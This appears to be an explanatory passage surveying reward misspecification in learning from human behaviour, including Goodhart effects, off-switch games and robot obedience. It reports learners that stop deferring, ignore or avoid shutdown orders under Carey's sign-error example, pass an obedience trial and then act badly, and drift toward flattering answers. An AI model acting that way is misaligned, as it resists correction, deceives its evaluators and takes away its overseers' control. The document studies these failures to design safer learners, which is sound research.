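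This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain it geometrically in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The total reward is then a linear function of these frequencies, and the possible policies fill a region with flat faces. In the interior, the steepest way to raise the inferred reward also raises the true one, provided the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. At a face, such as the renter's budget, the learner can raise the inferred reward further only by trading some of one thing for another, which may lower the true reward.

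Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in gridworlds, random environments and branching trees, using mixtures of two random rewards as the wrong reward. The true reward first rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. This figure depends on how they drew the rewards, so we can't infer from it how common the problem is in real tasks.

They also prove when to stop. If the angle between the true and inferred rewards is at most θ, a change of policy can't lower the true reward as long as

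(gain in inferred reward) / (distance between the policies) ≥ sin θ × (length of the inferred reward).

For the renter, the angle is 8.3 degrees and the right-hand side is 0.18. The proportional increase gains 1.22 per unit of distance, while the move into quiet gains only 0.04, so the rule stops the learner at 10.9. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but the average loss of true reward from stopping early ranged from about 10% in random environments to 44% in gridworlds with a cliff. The rule also requires an upper limit on θ, and a limit that is too low may give no protection.

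### When regret stays low

The average error can also be small even when the error in a rare case is large. Suppose a driver usually takes one of two roads, worth 1 and 0, but once in a thousand trips takes a mountain road worth −10. The learner values the first two correctly but infers a value of 2 for the mountain road, perhaps because it overestimates how much the driver likes scenery. Averaged over the driver's trips, the error is only 0.012. But because the learner values the mountain road most, it takes that road every time and does worse than the best road by 11 per trip.

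If the person takes every action at least a fraction m of the time, and the average error over their choices is ε, the regret is at most ε/m. This is because the regret can't exceed the error on the best action plus the error on the action the learner picks, and each of these actions has a weight of at least m in the average. Here the limit is 0.012/0.001 = 12. A small average error therefore guarantees low regret only if every action the learner might choose appears reasonably often in the record.

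If the record doesn't, the learner can stay close to what the person already does. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study rewards that correlate with the true one under some base policy, such as ordinary human behaviour. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and let r be their correlation. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy's gain in true reward is at least

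r × (gain in inferred reward) − √((1 − r²) × χ²),

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. Suppose r = 0.9, the inferred rewards follow a normal distribution, and the learner picks at random from some top fraction of the actions, as ranked by inferred reward.

| Actions the learner picks from | Gain in inferred reward | Guaranteed gain in true reward |
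|---|---|---|
| Best 50% | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Best 20% | 1.40 | 0.39 |
| Best 10% | 1.75 | 0.27 |
| Best 5% | 2.06 | −0.04 |
| Best 1% | 2.67 | −1.94 |

The guarantee is for the worst case. A learner whose errors were unrelated to its choices would keep 90% of the inferred gain in every row. But even with a correlation of 0.9, picking from the best 5% could leave the person worse off.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties for departing from the base policy in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood sugar control, and in training a language model. Language model developers already penalise changes in the probabilities of individual actions. Penalising changes in how often each state and action occurs gave a higher true reward in all of these environments.

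*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the same risk for language models by writing the learned reward as α times an answer's true acceptability plus (1 − α) times some irrelevant feature that the preference data happen to favour. Suppose α = 0.8, a plain answer is 80% acceptable, and a flattering answer is only 60% acceptable but has the irrelevant feature. The plain answer's learned reward is 0.64 and the flattering answer's is 0.68. A model that initially gave each answer half the time would move towards the flattering one, and its average acceptability would fall from 70% to 60%.

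### Growing certain of the wrong reward

These precautions would be easier if a learner knew when to doubt its inference. A Bayesian learner does keep track of its uncertainty, but only among the hypotheses it considers. Let p be the person's real policy, and let π₁ and π₂ be the policies that the learner's model predicts under two rewards. With each observation, the log odds in favour of the first reward change on average by

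(divergence of π₂ from p) − (divergence of π₁ from p).

If this difference isn't zero, the odds grow exponentially with the amount of data, even if both predictions are wrong.

Suppose the train is better by 0.2 for the earlier commuter, who still goes to the café on 60% of mornings because they also value its choice of footpaths. A learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and considers two equally likely hypotheses, that the train is better by 0.2 or that the café route is better by 0.2. Under the first, the commuter would go to the café on 45% of mornings, and under the second, on 55%. Neither matches the actual 60%, but the second is closer. Each café morning adds 0.2 to the second hypothesis's log odds and each train morning subtracts 0.2, so on average they rise by about 0.04 a morning.

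| Mornings | Odds in favour of the false hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 100 | 65 to 1 |
| 365 | About 4 million to 1 |

A learner with the correct model would put the odds at only about 850 to 1 in favour of the train after the same year. The learner with the wrong model is therefore wrong and far more confident, and more mornings at the same café increase its confidence further. As *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes, the underlying fault is that such a learner tries to identify the correct hypothesis among those it has without checking whether any of them is correct.

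### When a learner stops deferring

Confidence also determines whether a learner lets people correct it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act, switch itself off, or defer to a human, who then allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot tries to maximise the human's reward but is uncertain what that reward is. A rational human blocks only harmful actions, so the robot has a reason to defer.

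This reason is weaker when the human makes mistakes. Suppose the robot believes that its planned action is worth +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, that being switched off is worth 0, and that the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. Acting is worth 2p − 1 and deferring is worth p − e. Deferring beats acting only if 1 − p is greater than e, so the robot defers only while it thinks its plan is more likely to be wrong than the human's decision.

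Suppose the learner in the last example plans to send the commuter to the café instead of the train, and the commuter would wrongly accept or reject such a plan 1% of the time. After about 110 typical mornings, the learner assigns a 99% probability to the café being better and stops asking for approval, even though the commuter would usually have rejected the plan.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, for any beliefs about the reward and any pattern of human irrationality. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) replace the abstract beliefs with ones the robot learns from the human's recorded preferences. They again find that the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants. But they assume the robot knows how noisy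 the human's choices are, so the result doesn't cover a robot with the wrong model of human behaviour.

Deferring isn't always right, even when the human is rational and the model is correct. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an assistant has code for deleting files that works on only one of two versions of an operating system. The assistant knows which version the code needs, but only the human knows which version the computer runs. The paper shows that when each side has information the other lacks, the best joint plan can have the assistant sometimes act without asking.

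### Should robots obey?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines a robot's choice between following an order and acting on the reward it has inferred. On each round, a human orders one of several actions, and the robot carries out that action or another. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features. Only the human knows the weights, and the robot treats each order as evidence about them. Milli and colleagues measure the robot's obedience (how often it follows orders) and its autonomy advantage (how much more reward it earns than a robot that always obeys).

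A robot that has a correct model and acts on its average estimate of the reward weights does at least as well, in expectation, as it would by always obeying the human. If the human is perfectly rational, the robot always obeys. If the human makes mistakes, the robot gains by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it gains more when the human makes more mistakes.

Milli and colleagues then give the robot a wrong model. If only β is wrong, a maximum-likelihood robot takes the same actions as before, but a Bayesian robot may act differently. They therefore suggest that the Bayesian robot, though optimal in theory, may be a worse choice in practice than the simpler maximum-likelihood robot.

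Missing features do more damage. Suppose a car can take a fast, cheap road, a slow, expensive one, or one exactly halfway between them in time and cost. The owner orders the middle road because it has the fewest bends. If the car's model includes only time and cost, no weights make the middle road the best, so the car refuses the order. In simulations with ten actions and ten true features, a robot that lacked some of the features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it should have but still had an advantage over the one that always obeyed.

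This result suggests a test. A maximum-likelihood robot that has seen only one order should agree with it unless no weights could justify it. Milli and colleagues have the robot obey the first ten orders and check how often it would have agreed with each order taken alone. If it would often have disagreed, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did not make the others perform worse.

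The test detects some missing features but not a wrong noise model. A robot passes whenever some set of weights would justify each order, regardless of how the human chose it. The commuter's learner would also pass, because both the train and the café can be the best option under some reward.

### A reward with the wrong sign

Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that deference based on uncertainty fails when people need it most. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a setting in which a robot tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing what it is.) In Carey's example, a parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, and a safe action is worth 1. There is a 90% chance that the programmers entered this formula correctly. Otherwise they made a sign error, and the robot believes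 the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

A robot with the sign error takes the risky action whatever it learns about θ, because it expects a reward of 2 or 54. In 5% of all cases, the robot has this error and θ = 1, which contributes −2.5 to the expected reward. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the total expected reward is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 2.5 = −1.05.

Adding an off switch doesn't help. If the human orders the robot to shut down after it has started on the risky path, the robot expects a reward of 0 for shutting down and at least 2 for continuing. It allows for occasional human mistakes, so it can interpret the order as one. The earlier results about deference don't apply, because they assume that the robot's beliefs about the reward follow correctly from the evidence.

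Carey then tries several repairs:

- The programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders. The human can now order the safe action and, if the robot disobeys, shut it down, for an expected total of 0.9. But a robot that can avoid the place where the order would reach it will do so.
- The robot gets a large reward for shutting down. It then shuts down even when it is working correctly, and the human gains nothing.
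- The robot gets the same reward for shutting down as it expects from continuing. This works if avoiding the switch costs the robot something, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit.

The size of the loss in this example depends on the value chosen for the worst outcome. With the same probabilities, the expected total would be positive if that value were above −29. The robot would refuse to shut down in either case, and Carey notes that a wrong prior or discount rate could have the same effect. A wrong behavioural model can too, since it can reverse an inferred preference even when the code has no errors.

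Carey also gives a counterexample to the test that Milli and colleagues propose. A robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action could predict the human's orders perfectly during the trial period, then perform the bad version every time. Milli and colleagues had already concluded that robots should err on the side of obedience until their models improve. Carey goes further and calls for a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system is wrong, and that the robot has some small incentive to keep.

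Later work repeats this warning but doesn't settle the matter. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites Carey in warning that a robot may still resist correction if its uncertainty about the reward is badly specified. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a shutdown instruction to the assistance game. It requires, much as Carey does, that the robot neither block nor cause its own shutdown and that it otherwise work effectively.

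### Checking whether any reward fits

A learner can look for signs that its model is wrong instead of relying on deference. Bobu and colleagues let a robot infer β together with the reward. If the person cares about something that the robot's model includes, some reward should explain their behaviour well, with a high β. If no reward does, their behaviour looks random and the fitted β is low. The robot can then ask for clarification or ignore the input. The reward weights must have a fixed length for this to work, since doubling them has the same effect as doubling β.

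Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee past a laptop. The robot's model included speed, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave a high β for the right reward. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, β was low for every reward, because the model didn't include distance from the person.

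In a second study, another twelve people pushed the arm to correct its path. When they corrected something outside the robot's model, the robot that estimated β had significantly lower regret than one with a fixed β. The difference was not significant when the model included what they were correcting.

The method fails when a wrong reward fits the person's behavior. From a different starting position, some participants who were protecting themselves also kept the cup away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often with flexible models, because some reward may always fit. Milli and colleagues advise including extra features because they make a robot more obedient, but extra features also make it harder to notice that the model is wrong.

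A low β also doesn't show what is wrong. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish missing features from an error in the Boltzmann model, and a careless person would also produce a low β. An error in the behavioural model can even raise β. If the commuter's learner could adjust β, it would fit the café visits perfectly with the café better by 0.2 and a β of 2.1, about twice its starting value. Judged by β, the learner's model of the commuter would then look better than expected.

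### Testing the reward in a new environment

A change of environment could expose this error. If one of the two footpaths closes, the commuter loses the bonus for having a choice and goes to the café on 45% of mornings, but the learner still predicts 60%. After 100 mornings, it would observe about 15 fewer visits than it predicted, a gap of three standard deviations.

Such tests can detect wrong discount rates, wrong beliefs about what actions lead to, and other errors whose effects change with the environment. They can't detect errors that produce correct predictions everywhere, such as the reversed planner and reward from the impossibility result. They may also miss a habit that affects every environment in the same way. For example, if the worse option is always on the left, testing new options in the same layout won't reveal that the person favours the left.

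Villin and colleagues study a learner that chooses its test environments. They note that their guarantees don't cover a person who never acts randomly, because their method relies on random variation in the person's actions to identify the reward.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

A learner can also compare what people do with what they say, or demonstrations with corrections. Bobu and colleagues argue that one wrong hypothesis is less likely to explain all the evidence when the evidence is more varied. If the errors differ between sources, a conflict between demonstrations and comparisons, for example, may reveal that the noise model for one of them is wrong, but a bias that affects both the actions and the answers would go unnoticed.

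The learner has to check for the conflict before it combines the evidence. Suppose that after a year of observations, the learner queries the commuter about which route is better, and the commuter answers "the train". If the learner treats such answers as 95% reliable, it divides its odds against the train by 19, from about 4 million to 1 to about 220,000 to 1. The true answer barely lowers its confidence in the wrong route, because it processed 365 mornings of biased evidence as if its model of the commuter's choices were certain to be right.

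People can also choose actions that reveal more about their goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows why this may be necessary even when the learner's model is correct. Suppose an action is the single best choice under the true goal but is tied for best with one other action under another goal. If the learner initially considers both goals equally likely, seeing a perfectly rational person take that action raises its belief in the true goal only to two thirds. Someone who knew the learner was watching could pick a more revealing action, if one exists. But a learner that expects people to teach it may misread people who are not trying to.

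### Acting cautiously

Caution can limit the damage from an error, though it doesn't identify the error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes weakening a learner's updates wherever the inferred reward is likely to be badly wrong. This suits errors caused by a lack of data, because a learner can often detect where it has little data. It is less suited to errors caused by a wrong behavioural model, which may make the learner most confident where it has the most data. After a year with the commuter, a learner that relied on its own uncertainty would not weaken its updates.

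Staying close to the person's existing behaviour doesn't depend on the learner's confidence, so it offers some protection against errors that nobody has noticed. The guarantee behind the table above still requires the inferred reward to correlate with the true one, which it doesn't when the learner infers a preference backwards. A strong penalty for departing from the person's behaviour can then only keep the learner from moving far in the wrong direction. The penalty also preserves the person's mistakes, so a learner that stayed close to the behaviour of the smoker who wants to quit would keep buying cigarettes.
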